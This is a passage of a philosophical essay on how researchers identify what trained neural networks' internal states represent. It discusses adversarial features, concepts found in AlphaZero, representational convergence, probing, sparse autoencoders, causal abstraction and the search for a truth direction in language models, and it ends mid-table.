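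Hochstein thinks these views also lead to different research, but he exaggerates the difference. Scientists have changed features of a rat's surroundings to see how its place cells respond, and he argues that such experiments are important only to someone who thinks there is a content to find. As Heemskerk explains, however, Egan's theory proper includes facts about how internal states vary with things in the environment, so Egan has a reason to run the same experiments, even if she would describe the results differently. Hochstein himself allows that the same interventions fit more than one interpretation of cognitive maps. If so, people with different views of representation can share a record of what researchers changed and what happened next.

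They cannot be sure, though, that this shared record contains everything that matters. Hochstein also cites Helen Longino's work on aggression research, in which each approach leaves out causes that another measures. The invented case has the same weakness. Someone sorted the photographs by animal and background before testing the state. If they had sorted only by animal, the results would have been 101 of 200 wolves and 96 of 200 huskies, which would have hidden the role of snow. Even the supposedly neutral description uses the categories "husky" and "wolf", which came from breeders and zoologists.

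Baker and colleagues make the same point about evidence of use. They say conclusions about content are "theory-laden, not theory-neutral", because they depend on hypotheses about the system's goals. Dephlogistication is an even harder case for the default, because nobody could match it to anything real without the theory of electrons.

These objections rule out neutrality if it means describing a state without any theory. The default requires only that researchers not favour a candidate at the start because science recognises it. They can use any theory to suggest candidates. A zoologist may propose "wolf" and an engineer "pale background", and the state's responses then count for or against each. In the case of phlogiston, the theory of electrons supplied a candidate, and the reason to accept it is that it explains the chemists' success.

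Researchers can also depend less on ready-made categories. Shi and colleagues measured whether a face patch treats a single picture as a face by checking whether the ranking of cells by response reverses over time. The reversal was clear for human and monkey faces, varied for dogs' faces and was weaker for objects that look like faces. With this method, nobody has to decide beforehand whether a dog's face counts as a face. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* defines a neuron's preference by the images that activate it most and least. In V4, an area of the visual cortex, such preferences may combine colour, texture, curvature and the structure of objects. Researchers still choose the images and the measurements, so these methods reduce the influence of existing categories without removing it.

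### Whose purposes fix the content?

Egan thinks that a state's content depends on what a researcher wants to explain and to whom, even when the researcher has a good description of what the state tracks and does. She calls trying to find the single correct content of the frog's prey detector "something of a fool's errand". One of her other examples is the structure in Marr's theory of vision that scientists call an edge representation. Its causes include changes in depth, surface orientation, lighting and how much light a surface reflects. If that list is too disjunctive to be useful, a theorist may say instead that the structure represents a sharp change in the image.

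On her view, a scientist could reasonably use a recognised kind just because readers will understand it. "Wolf" might be a better gloss than "husky or wolf, on snow" in a short account of what the network is for, but it would be a bad one in a warning about where the network fails. The preference for scientific kinds would then be a matter of communication, and we could learn little about the network from it.

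Richmond also makes content depend on interests, but he gives more attention to what limits the choice of content. He thinks scientists talk of representation so that they can model the brain using structure borrowed from another domain. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe one part, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion, which helps them work out what the gears do. Neuroscientists similarly use relations between places to model how a rat's brain finds a way home. For Richmond, a brain area represents "whatever domain provides the best models for it", given our interests and questions.

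That still excludes many answers. Activity in a rodent's hippocampus correlates with both the animal's location and the direction it intends to turn. Richmond cites evidence that the second correlation exists only because the animals tend to move to one side when they are about to turn. Location therefore gives the better model, even if a scientist is more interested in intentions.

The same distinction resolves much of the worry about purposes. An ecologist may ask whether the invented network can count wolves, and an engineer may ask why it goes wrong. They will choose different descriptions, but both must accept that only 6 of 100 wolves on grass turned the state on. A purpose can determine which question someone asks without determining the answer. If two good answers remain after all the tests, as "fly" and "flying nutritious object" did for Shea's frog, a researcher may reasonably choose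 between them by purpose.

Accepting Egan's view would still weaken the argument for the default, because that argument assumes that content helps to explain what a system does. If content is only a gloss, the argument supports a rule about good description but leaves open whether there is any further fact about what the state represents. Richmond's view is also hard to reconcile with the strong version of the default. He counts agreement with other models of the brain and behaviour as a reason to prefer one description to another, so what scientists already know can count in a candidate's favour once researchers have compared how well the candidates fit.

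## Do trained networks use distinctions that match no human concept?

The invented wolf classifier had a state that tracked "husky or wolf, on snow". No single English word covers that, but the description uses only familiar concepts, and anyone can apply it to a new photograph. People might grasp other distinctions only after long practice, as chess players learn to recognise a promising attack. They might never grasp some, because they cannot perceive the differences involved or because every accurate description is too long to follow. Writers who call networks "alien" often don't distinguish between these possibilities, although the evidence for them differs a great deal.

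### Patterns that people cannot see

The best early evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then called it a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such alterations exploit patterns that occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their labels. Many researchers had regarded the errors as quirks of the networks.

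They call these patterns "features", meaning functions that assign a number to each image. A feature in this sense is something a network could measure, not a state inside it. Suppose that a network has to separate two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images x. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

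E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Some features pass the first test but fail the second. For example, suppose dogs average +5 and cats −5 on a measure of ear shape, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class. On a faint pattern in the pixels, dogs average +0.5 and cats −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The faint pattern separates the classes far better, because its averages are ten standard deviations apart and those for ear shape are only two. But an adversary who can shift each number by 1 can lower the dogs' average for ear shape only to +4, while moving their average for the faint pattern to −0.5, the same as the cats' average. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it favors using the faint pattern.

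To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels looked wrong. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose another class such as "cat", and altered the pixels slightly until a standard network classified it as "cat". They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

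One version assigned the new class at random, so the visible content of a photograph was almost unrelated to its label. The other used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat and every cat a bird. A network that relied on visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs "cats" and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs from two standard collections.

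| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score about 10%, so the new networks must have learned something that carries over to unaltered photographs. Some visible information may have leaked into the random version, but in the fixed-rule version any such leak would have lowered the score. The computer scientist Eric Wallace objected that the altered images came from a network trained on correct labels, so the second network may have picked up some of what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the invisible patterns could have carried that information.

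*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights and make no direct use of those patterns. The patterns may also be less foreign to human concepts than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some that seem meaningless in isolation but are linked to visible ones, and others that are accidents of the dataset, unconnected to anything visible.

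These experiments show that networks use differences people cannot see, but this reflects a limit of human perception more than of human concepts. People cannot see ultraviolet light, yet they have a concept of it and can detect it with instruments. Nobody in these experiments described an individual pattern, so we don't know whether a short description is possible. The experiments also show that networks use the patterns collectively, but they did not identify an internal state that stands for any one pattern.

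### An artefact or a property of the thing?

A pattern that reliably predicts the label "cat" may not be a property of cats. Researchers had tended to treat patterns that people can't see as either random noise or real structure in the data, but in 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some may be artefacts. An artefact arises regularly from the interaction between an instrument and the world, as lens flare does in a camera. It can carry real information and still mislead anyone who doesn't know where it comes from. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener will conclude that the horn itself has changed, while someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

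Buckner did not assume that the invisible patterns are artefacts. Many birds have four types of colour-sensitive cone cell, while people have three, and they can see real differences between feathers that look identical to people. A network might similarly detect something real about cats that people cannot see.

He suggested comparing many different kinds of network, because a pattern that all of them find is less likely to be an artefact of one. Ilyas and colleagues had already made such a comparison by training five network designs on altered photographs made with a sixth network. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the sixth network's adversarial examples, which suggests that different designs pick up the same patterns. But all these networks learn from similar photographs and process them in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence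 than agreement between a thermometer and a chemical test would be.

Some candidates resemble grue. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a feature can count as useful and easy to disrupt because it combines a useful visible property with a useless invisible one. Buckner compares such a feature to grue because a simpler property would predict at least as well. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such combinations cannot explain their results, since a network that had learned only the useless part would have failed on ordinary photographs.

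Researchers can describe what a network responds to, and how it uses the response, before they settle Buckner's question, but they need an answer before they rely on the network elsewhere. A pattern that comes from how the photographs were processed may vanish with a new camera, whereas a real property of cats should remain. The pattern's scientific standing therefore matters late in the inquiry, as the weak version of the neutral default allows.

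### Familiar mathematics in an unexpected place

A network's states sometimes seem unfamiliar only until someone thinks of the right comparison. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published a study of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes their study in the work that extended research on networks' internal mechanisms from image models to language models.

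On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Most people would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead learned to treat numbers as angles and to add them by rotation. On the clock, 9 corresponds to 270 degrees and 5 to 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can calculate that direction by multiplying and adding, using the identities

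cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

A researcher who searched only for a running total and a step that subtracts 12 would have found neither, and might have concluded that the states meant nothing. But the states matched rotation, an old mathematical concept that the task did not suggest. Failing to find the expected concept is therefore poor evidence that no human concept fits.

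### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people have missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such concepts and teach them to leading players (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with a task once everything irrelevant has been removed. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activation space, and looked for the vector v that

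minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to the constraints for that concept,

where v₁ to v_d are the vector's components. Minimising this sum tends to set most components to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The method also drew on AlphaZero's search through possible continuations, so a direction could stand for a plan that unfolds over several moves and not just for a feature of one position.

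Schut and colleagues then used two filters to discard most ordinary concepts. A direction counted as new only if it carried information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and as teachable only if it helped another AI system that did not already have the concept. They turned the remaining directions into chess puzzles and gave the puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four became better at finding the moves it preferred. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

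This is the clearest evidence of a distinction that people can learn. The grandmasters' comments indicated that they understood the plans, which often combined known chess ideas in ways that broke with traditional principles. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The novelty test also compared games rather than what players understand, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in human play.

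Schut and colleagues selected the AlphaZero concepts that were easy to teach, so we cannot tell from their study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unlearnable for people. A concept that failed the teachability test might be one that people cannot learn, or it might be a direction that carried little useful information.

### New words for new distinctions

The grandmasters learned from examples without needing names for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that names would help. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They propose inventing words, some for human concepts that we want machines to learn and others for machine concepts that we want to understand. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations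 but specific enough to convey something precise.

Researchers introduced one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both worked, which shows that people can give a model a new word for a concept they already have. But because length and variety are ordinary human ideas, this does not show that a model had a concept that people lacked.

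It is also easier to supply a missing word than to find out what the word should cover. Egan's "edgedow", which covers edges and shadows, took one sentence to introduce. A new name could even hide the fact that nobody has worked out what it covers. Researchers who call a state "concept 47" and can switch it on at will still don't know its content.

### Parts that do the work of concepts

It is misleading to ask whether networks' concepts differ from ours if networks have none. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that current networks probably lack concepts but have parts that serve some of the same functions. On his view, concepts are stable, open to revision and easy to recombine. Some animals meet this fairly undemanding standard. Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex could say whether two unfamiliar objects were the same or different in colour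 or shape, which required him to separate colour from shape and apply both to new objects.

Boge calls part of a network a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in all of those tasks but fails to do so in some other task. His main evidence is a 2018 study by David Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. They identified units whose activity correlated with trees. As they switched off more of these units, the network drew fewer trees. In drawing, then, the units did what a concept of a tree would do.

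The same network had units that produced greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that if smudges are as much a part of bedrooms for the network as beds are, it has probably learned correlations between pixels rather than a concept of a bed. This assumes that the smudges are meaningless, which is close to the preference for recognised categories that the neutral default is meant to prevent. Bau and colleagues had a better reason to treat the smudge units as faults, because the network was supposed to produce realistic pictures and its pictures were more realistic without those units.

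Under Boge's definition, a network's proxies can let it outperform people at some tasks. He draws on the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language. Engineers compare a network to Clever Hans if it relies on a cue that fails outside its training data, such as snow in the background of wolf photos. In the reverse case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a network predicts well because it has found a property that carries over to new cases, but researchers don't understand its success because they have no concept of that property.

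DeepMind's AlphaFold2 may use distinctions that match no human concept. In a 2020 competition, it predicted protein shapes to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. Earlier that year, a staff member at the protein-folding project Foldit had written that AlphaFold "hasn't directly increased our understanding of how protein sequence relates to structure". But researchers may be unable to follow a network only because it combines thousands of familiar regularities at once. In particle physics, another of Boge's examples, networks seem to calculate quantities that physicists have already named and also calculate from detector readings. This is evidence that the networks use proxies for human concepts, not new concepts.

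### Why counting cannot settle the matter

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, go further than Boge and suggest that language models may use distinctions for which there is no adequate human concept. They call the states involved "xeno-representations", from the Greek for "foreign". If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are what remains:

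X = M \ H.

Locating a state is different from interpreting it. Researchers have located a state when they can find it repeatedly, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it. They have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it stands for. They can often locate a state without interpreting it, since a set of coordinates is enough to identify it even if nobody knows what it represents. This fits the neutral default well, although the default also requires saying what the state tracks, which is already a step towards interpretation.

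Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility of xeno-representations with a counting argument:

1. Every description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. One can list all such strings in order, so there are only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers.
2. Mathematicians often treat the possible internal states of a network as an infinite set. A property of these states is any way of dividing them into two groups.
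3. By a theorem of Georg Cantor, an infinite set has more such divisions than there are whole numbers.
4. So some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and step 3 no longer applies. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and replace the infinite gap with a gap in description length. If there are N states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and most of them have no short description.

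A layer of ten on/off units has more properties than short texts can describe. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and each set of states is a property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. With 26 letters and a space, there are fewer than 10²⁸⁷ texts of up to 200 characters. Those texts can describe fewer than one in 10²¹ of the properties, even if every text describes a different one.

But almost all these properties are arbitrary lists of states that the layer never treats alike. The same calculation applies to ten light switches, so it does not show that a network has concepts beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues do not count such lists as representations, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether any trained model uses a distinction that people cannot express.

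There is also reason to think that the infinite version of the argument cannot apply to any real network, because a network's program and weights form a finite description of everything it computes. Any distinction the network uses can be described in terms such as "the inputs for which this unit exceeds 0.3 in this network", though that description may be useless to a person. The important question is therefore whether a distinction has a description that people can understand and apply to new cases, and counting properties cannot answer it.

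### What would count as a foreign distinction?

The examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are all hypothetical. In one, a single state responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call this "an expectation that is later revised", but the model's grouping could be more precise. Another imagined state, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say people could describe the echoid completely, which seems to exclude it from X by their own definition.

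The word "adequate" is ambiguous. If a concept is adequate only when people already have it, AlphaZero's chess plans were foreign before the grandmasters studied them and familiar afterwards. If a concept is adequate whenever people could acquire it with enough help, the plans were never foreign, and it becomes very hard to show that anything is, because a state that researchers have not yet interpreted might still be interpreted later.

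Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, based on how researchers search. Interpretability studies mostly report familiar concepts, such as sentiment, place and refusal. Models may contain little else, but many methods begin with a concept that a person has chosen. A probe for sentiment will not discover something that nobody thought to label, so the many familiar results are weak evidence about what else a model contains. Still, language models learn mainly from human writing, so we should expect a large overlap with human concepts anyway.

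Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained artificial agents to solve a task together by exchanging symbols. The agents achieved nearly perfect scores with codes that people found hard to interpret. But an unfamiliar code can carry a familiar message, as an encrypted telegram does, so the result leaves open whether the content of the agents' messages was also strange.

### Do networks agree with one another?

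Huh and colleagues propose that large models converge on a shared representation of reality, which seems to count against the idea that networks use distinctions matching no human concept. If every capable network ends up drawing the same distinctions, they are at least not quirks of one network. But whether networks converge depends on how one measures convergence.

Two networks represent the same photograph with different numbers, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents similarly. Global measures use the similarities between all pairs of inputs, while local measures use only each input's nearest neighbours. For a local measure, researchers might list the ten photographs that each network represents most similarly to a certain photograph of a husky. If six photographs appear on both lists, the overlap is 60%. Researchers then average the overlap over all the inputs.

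Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on such measures even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values in a layer's state. For many global measures, the score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to

d / n,

where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the chance score, as long as the width is small compared with the number of inputs. For neighbour lists of length k, the expected chance overlap is

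k / (n − 1).

With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs this is 1%, however wide the networks are.

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best score for deeper networks is more likely to be high by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that its state for a husky might be paired with the other network's state for a teapot. They recalculated the score for many different shuffles. If the original comparison had searched for the best pair of layers, they repeated that search for each shuffle. They then counted only the part of the original score that exceeded what chance could produce. After this correction, the growth in global similarity largely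 disappeared. The overlap between neighbour lists remained, even between image models and text models, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on a complete shared arrangement of them.

Later work disagrees about the global part of this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that three neighbour-based measures kept their upward trend after the correction while three global ones largely lost it, and leaves open what this contrast means. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the loss to how the correction handles the best match among layers. That alone may remove the trend in one common global measure, so networks could still be converging globally, although local agreement is better supported for now.

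### Why agreement between networks is not agreement with people

Adversarial examples show that networks can share distinctions that humans do not make. An alteration designed to fool one image network often fools separately trained networks too. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because the networks have learned the same patterns, which are invisible to people.

Overlapping neighbour lists also don't settle what two networks represent. Both networks may place a husky on snow next to a wolf on snow because both track dog-like animals, because both track pale backgrounds, or because one tracks the animals and the other the backgrounds. Landau and Keren suggest that researchers may need to examine what the networks' states do in particular tasks to distinguish these possibilities.

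Separately trained networks may also agree because they learn from overlapping collections of photographs and text, and because people tend to photograph and write about the same things in the same ways. If most pictures of wolves include snow, the networks may all come to associate the two. Their agreement would then reflect how people photograph wolves as much as what wolves are like.

How widely networks share a distinction and how easily people understand it can therefore vary independently, as Pierucci and colleagues also argue. Every large network might share a distinction that people cannot describe, and a single network might have one that a person would understand at once. To find out whether people make the same distinction, researchers have to compare the network with people. Lee and colleagues did this by comparing distances on the learned odour map with people's judgements of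 which smells were alike. Even a close match shows only that people respond to the distinction. They may have no word for it and may never have noticed making it.

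## How can a proposed referent be tested in a trained network?

To find out what a network's internal state refers to, researchers need a way to identify the state, at least two candidate referents, and an experiment whose result depends on which candidate is correct. Whether people make the same distinction as the network is a separate question.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods for identifying an internal state into three types. Researchers can compare a network's activity on inputs chosen to illustrate a concept. They can adjust an internal direction until the network's outputs score highly for the concept. Or they can use an algorithm to find patterns in the activity and then decide which concepts they match. All three methods rely on a list of concepts supplied by people, but at different stages.

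### Starting from a label

A researcher needs a list of categories before she can train a probe. Suppose she wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. She labels the words in a few thousand sentences as nouns, verbs and so on, runs the sentences through the model and records one layer's activity at each word. She then trains the probe to predict the labels from that activity and tests it on new sentences.

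*Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the score depends on the classifier and the labelled sentences as well as on the model. A powerful classifier might memorise which label goes with which word. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this by giving every word a random label and training the same kind of classifier again. If the classifier still does well, it can memorise labels, and its success with the real ones reveals little about the model.

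Network Dissection, a method for image classifiers, compares artificial neurons with a fixed vocabulary of visual concepts. A separate program marks the region of each photograph that shows a concept, such as an aeroplane or a tree, and researchers compare it with the region where a given neuron responds most strongly. If the neuron's region covers 100 pixels, the aeroplane covers 120 and they share 80, the overlap is 80 of the 140 pixels in either region, or 57%. Researchers name the neuron after the concept with the best overlap. They found a neuron for aeroplanes this way in a network trained only to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars.

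Räz (2023) objects in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that the best match on a limited list of concepts may be wrong because the right concept may not be on it. Letting people inspect the regions themselves removes that limit, but they may still name the wrong concept. Where we see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which occupies the same pixels.

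Concept activation vectors let users supply any concept they choose. For example, a user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then finds the flat boundary that best separates the network's activity on the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary is meant to stand for "striped", and the user can measure how strongly it is associated with an answer such as "zebra". However, the pictures don't determine which of their shared properties the direction stands for. If all the striped pictures also have high contrast, it may stand for high contrast instead.

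Even a variable that engineers name after one concept can come to represent something else. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a self-driving car with internal variables named "red light" and "pedestrian". A fixed rule makes the car stop if either variable is on, and engineers train the system only on whether the car should have stopped. The "red light" variable may then come on for pedestrians too, because the car stops correctly either way. Engineers can expose this by adding a rule that lets the car ignore a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. If a pedestrian turns on only the "red light" variable during an emergency, the car will drive on.

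### Finding states first and naming them later

A sparse autoencoder requires no labels while it searches. It approximates a layer's activity h as a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where each direction d has length 1 and each weight a is zero or positive. Training looks for directions that make

squared error + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

as small as possible on average. The second term penalises large weights, so most weights end up at zero for any given input, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Afterwards, people or another language model look at the inputs that give a direction its largest weights and think of a name for it. The human vocabulary comes in only at this stage, but a set of examples still fits many descriptions.

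The number of directions researchers allow also affects what they find. Suppose a layer has only two values, and that spaniels produce (4, 3) and poodles (4, −3), equally often. With one direction and a small penalty, the best choice is (1, 0), which recovers the 4 that the breeds share. Anyone inspecting it would call it "dog". With two directions, the best choices are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each of which reproduces one breed exactly with a weight of 5. There is now a direction for "spaniel" and one for "poodle" but none for "dog", although the network is the same. A third direction would not necessarily bring "dog" back, because rebuilding a spaniel from a "dog" direction and a breed correction takes a total weight of 4 + 3 = 7, which incurs a larger penalty than 5.

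This is called feature splitting, where "feature" means an internal vehicle. Many researchers treat it as a fault in the tool because they assume there is one true list of features still to find. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. Biologists divide an organism into organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and none of these divisions is the only real one.

There is a more awkward kind of variation, too. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that the same autoencoder can extract very different concepts from the same data if it merely starts from different random numbers. They give a small example of how two accounts can fit the same data perfectly. A state takes the values u and v equally often. On one account, concept A is present three quarters of the time and produces u two thirds of the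 time and v otherwise, while concept B is present the remaining quarter and always produces v. The frequency of u is then

¾ × ⅔ = ½,

as observed. On the other account, concepts C and D are equally common, C always produces u and D always produces v. Someone who observes v should conclude on the first account that A and B are equally likely, and on the second that D is certainly present. Squires and Ravikumar work out conditions under which only one account survives, apart from changes of name. But the conditions are assumptions about how concepts give rise to activity, and the recorded activity may not be enough to check them.

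These results count against a single correct list of features, but some lists can still be better than others. In the toy case, we can test how later layers use the second value by changing it from 3 to −3. If this never affects an output, the network doesn't use the breed distinction, and "dog" is the better description. If the output changes from "spaniel" to "poodle", a list containing only "dog" is incomplete.

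### Information, use and possible error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this sort of question into a procedure. She proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activity represents a property, and a test for each:

1. **Information.** The activity carries information about the property. A probe must be able to recover the property on new inputs.
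2. **Use.** The network uses that information in its task. If researchers reduce the information and leave everything else alone, the output should get worse in the way one would expect.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The state could, at least in principle, be wrong. If a wrong state caused a mistake, correcting the state should improve the output.

Changing a representation is evidence for a proposed referent only if the model's output changes in the way one would expect. Suppose a model completing "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model represents whether the subject is singular, reducing that information should move the probabilities towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, its performance has worsened, but that isn't evidence that it represents this.

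For the third criterion, Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would alter the model's internal state until probes classified the word as a noun, then check whether the model was more likely to accept the sentence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Both points may be fair against a general definition, but a task and a possible error are what we need to choose between referents, because rival referents often differ only in which responses count as mistakes.

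"Leave everything else alone" is the hardest instruction to follow. One popular method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe for a property, removes the part of the activity that the probe reads, and repeats until no linear probe works. Harding shows that this can disturb other properties as well. Suppose a state is (5, −1). The probe for number, meaning singular or plural, reads along (1, 0), and a probe for sentence structure reads along (0.6, 0.8). Their readings are

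- number: 1 × 5 + 0 × (−1) = 5
- structure: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1) = 2.2

Erasing number changes the state to (0, −1). This sets the reading for number to 0, but it also changes the reading for structure from 2.2 to −0.8. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, the experimenter can't tell which change caused the error.

A controlled intervention would change the state to (0, 2.75) instead. Number would still read 0, and structure would stay at 0.8 × 2.75 = 2.2. Harding recommends training probes for the rival properties and choosing interventions that leave their readings roughly unchanged. She also recommends training several probes for each property, since a network may not read its own states the way any one probe does.

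Someone has to draw up the list of rival referents, so the test also relies on human concepts. Harding suggests a long list, because extra probes take little effort, and expects some entries not to reduce easily to existing concepts. She allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties the state represents if they are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them.

### Testing a whole computation

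Causal abstraction extends the idea from one state to a whole computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, and B₂ is 1 if the last two match. The output C is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

A neural network might carry out this computation without containing anything labelled B₁. In their example, B₁ corresponds to two hidden units with the values

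max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁),

which are equal exactly when the first two inputs match. To test the match, researchers use an interchange intervention. They give the network the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0), for which both pairs match and C should be 1. They then replace the values of those two units with the values they would have for (1, 0, 0, 0). The circuit now predicts C = 0, because only the last pair matches. If the network agrees with the circuit after every such swap, the circuit is a good description of how it works.

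A successful test doesn't guarantee that the description is unique. A different circuit could store B₁ and a variable D that records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. Since B₁ and D determine B₂, each circuit translates exactly into the other, although a simple change to one may correspond to a complicated change to the other. The variables a network appears to have therefore depend on which interventions researchers allow, and Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules about interventions would admit too many claims about representation.

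The method is also better at establishing a state's role than what the state refers to in the world. It can show that two units record whether the first pair of inputs match, but not whether those inputs stand for coins, votes or light switches, because that depends on something outside the circuit.

### The search for a truth direction

Researchers have used many of these techniques to investigate whether a language model has an internal direction that separates true statements from false ones. Such a direction might reveal when a model asserts something it represents as false.

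In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal states for true and false statements about such things as cities and chemical elements, and had some success on topics they had left out of the training data. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels the year before. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and looked for a direction that gave the pair probabilities p and q with a low value of

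(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first part of the score requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises giving both statements a probability of one half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Truth meets both requirements, since exactly one of the two statements is true. But so does any other property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair, so a low score is weak evidence that the direction stands for truth.

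Later in 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both approaches on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France". Probes trained on ordinary statements generalised badly to them, and the unlabelled method did poorly too. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. They found one direction that varied with t and another that varied with t × s. On ordinary statements the two are identical, so a probe trained only on those may use both. If it weights them equally, its reading is

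t + (t × s),

which is 2 or −2 for ordinary statements and always 0 for negated ones.

The second quantity indicates whether the city is in the country, since it is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The early probes had not separated this from truth because their training data never required it.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built cleaner sets of simple statements, including negated ones, in which true statements were not always the more probable text. They found directions that separated true statements from false ones across several sets. Pushing a model's state along such a direction made the model more likely to label a false statement true, and pushing the other way had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't settle what the direction refers to, because a state that stood for "most people accept this" could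 affect the label in the same way.

The rivals come apart only on carefully chosen statements.

| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Likely to appear in text? |
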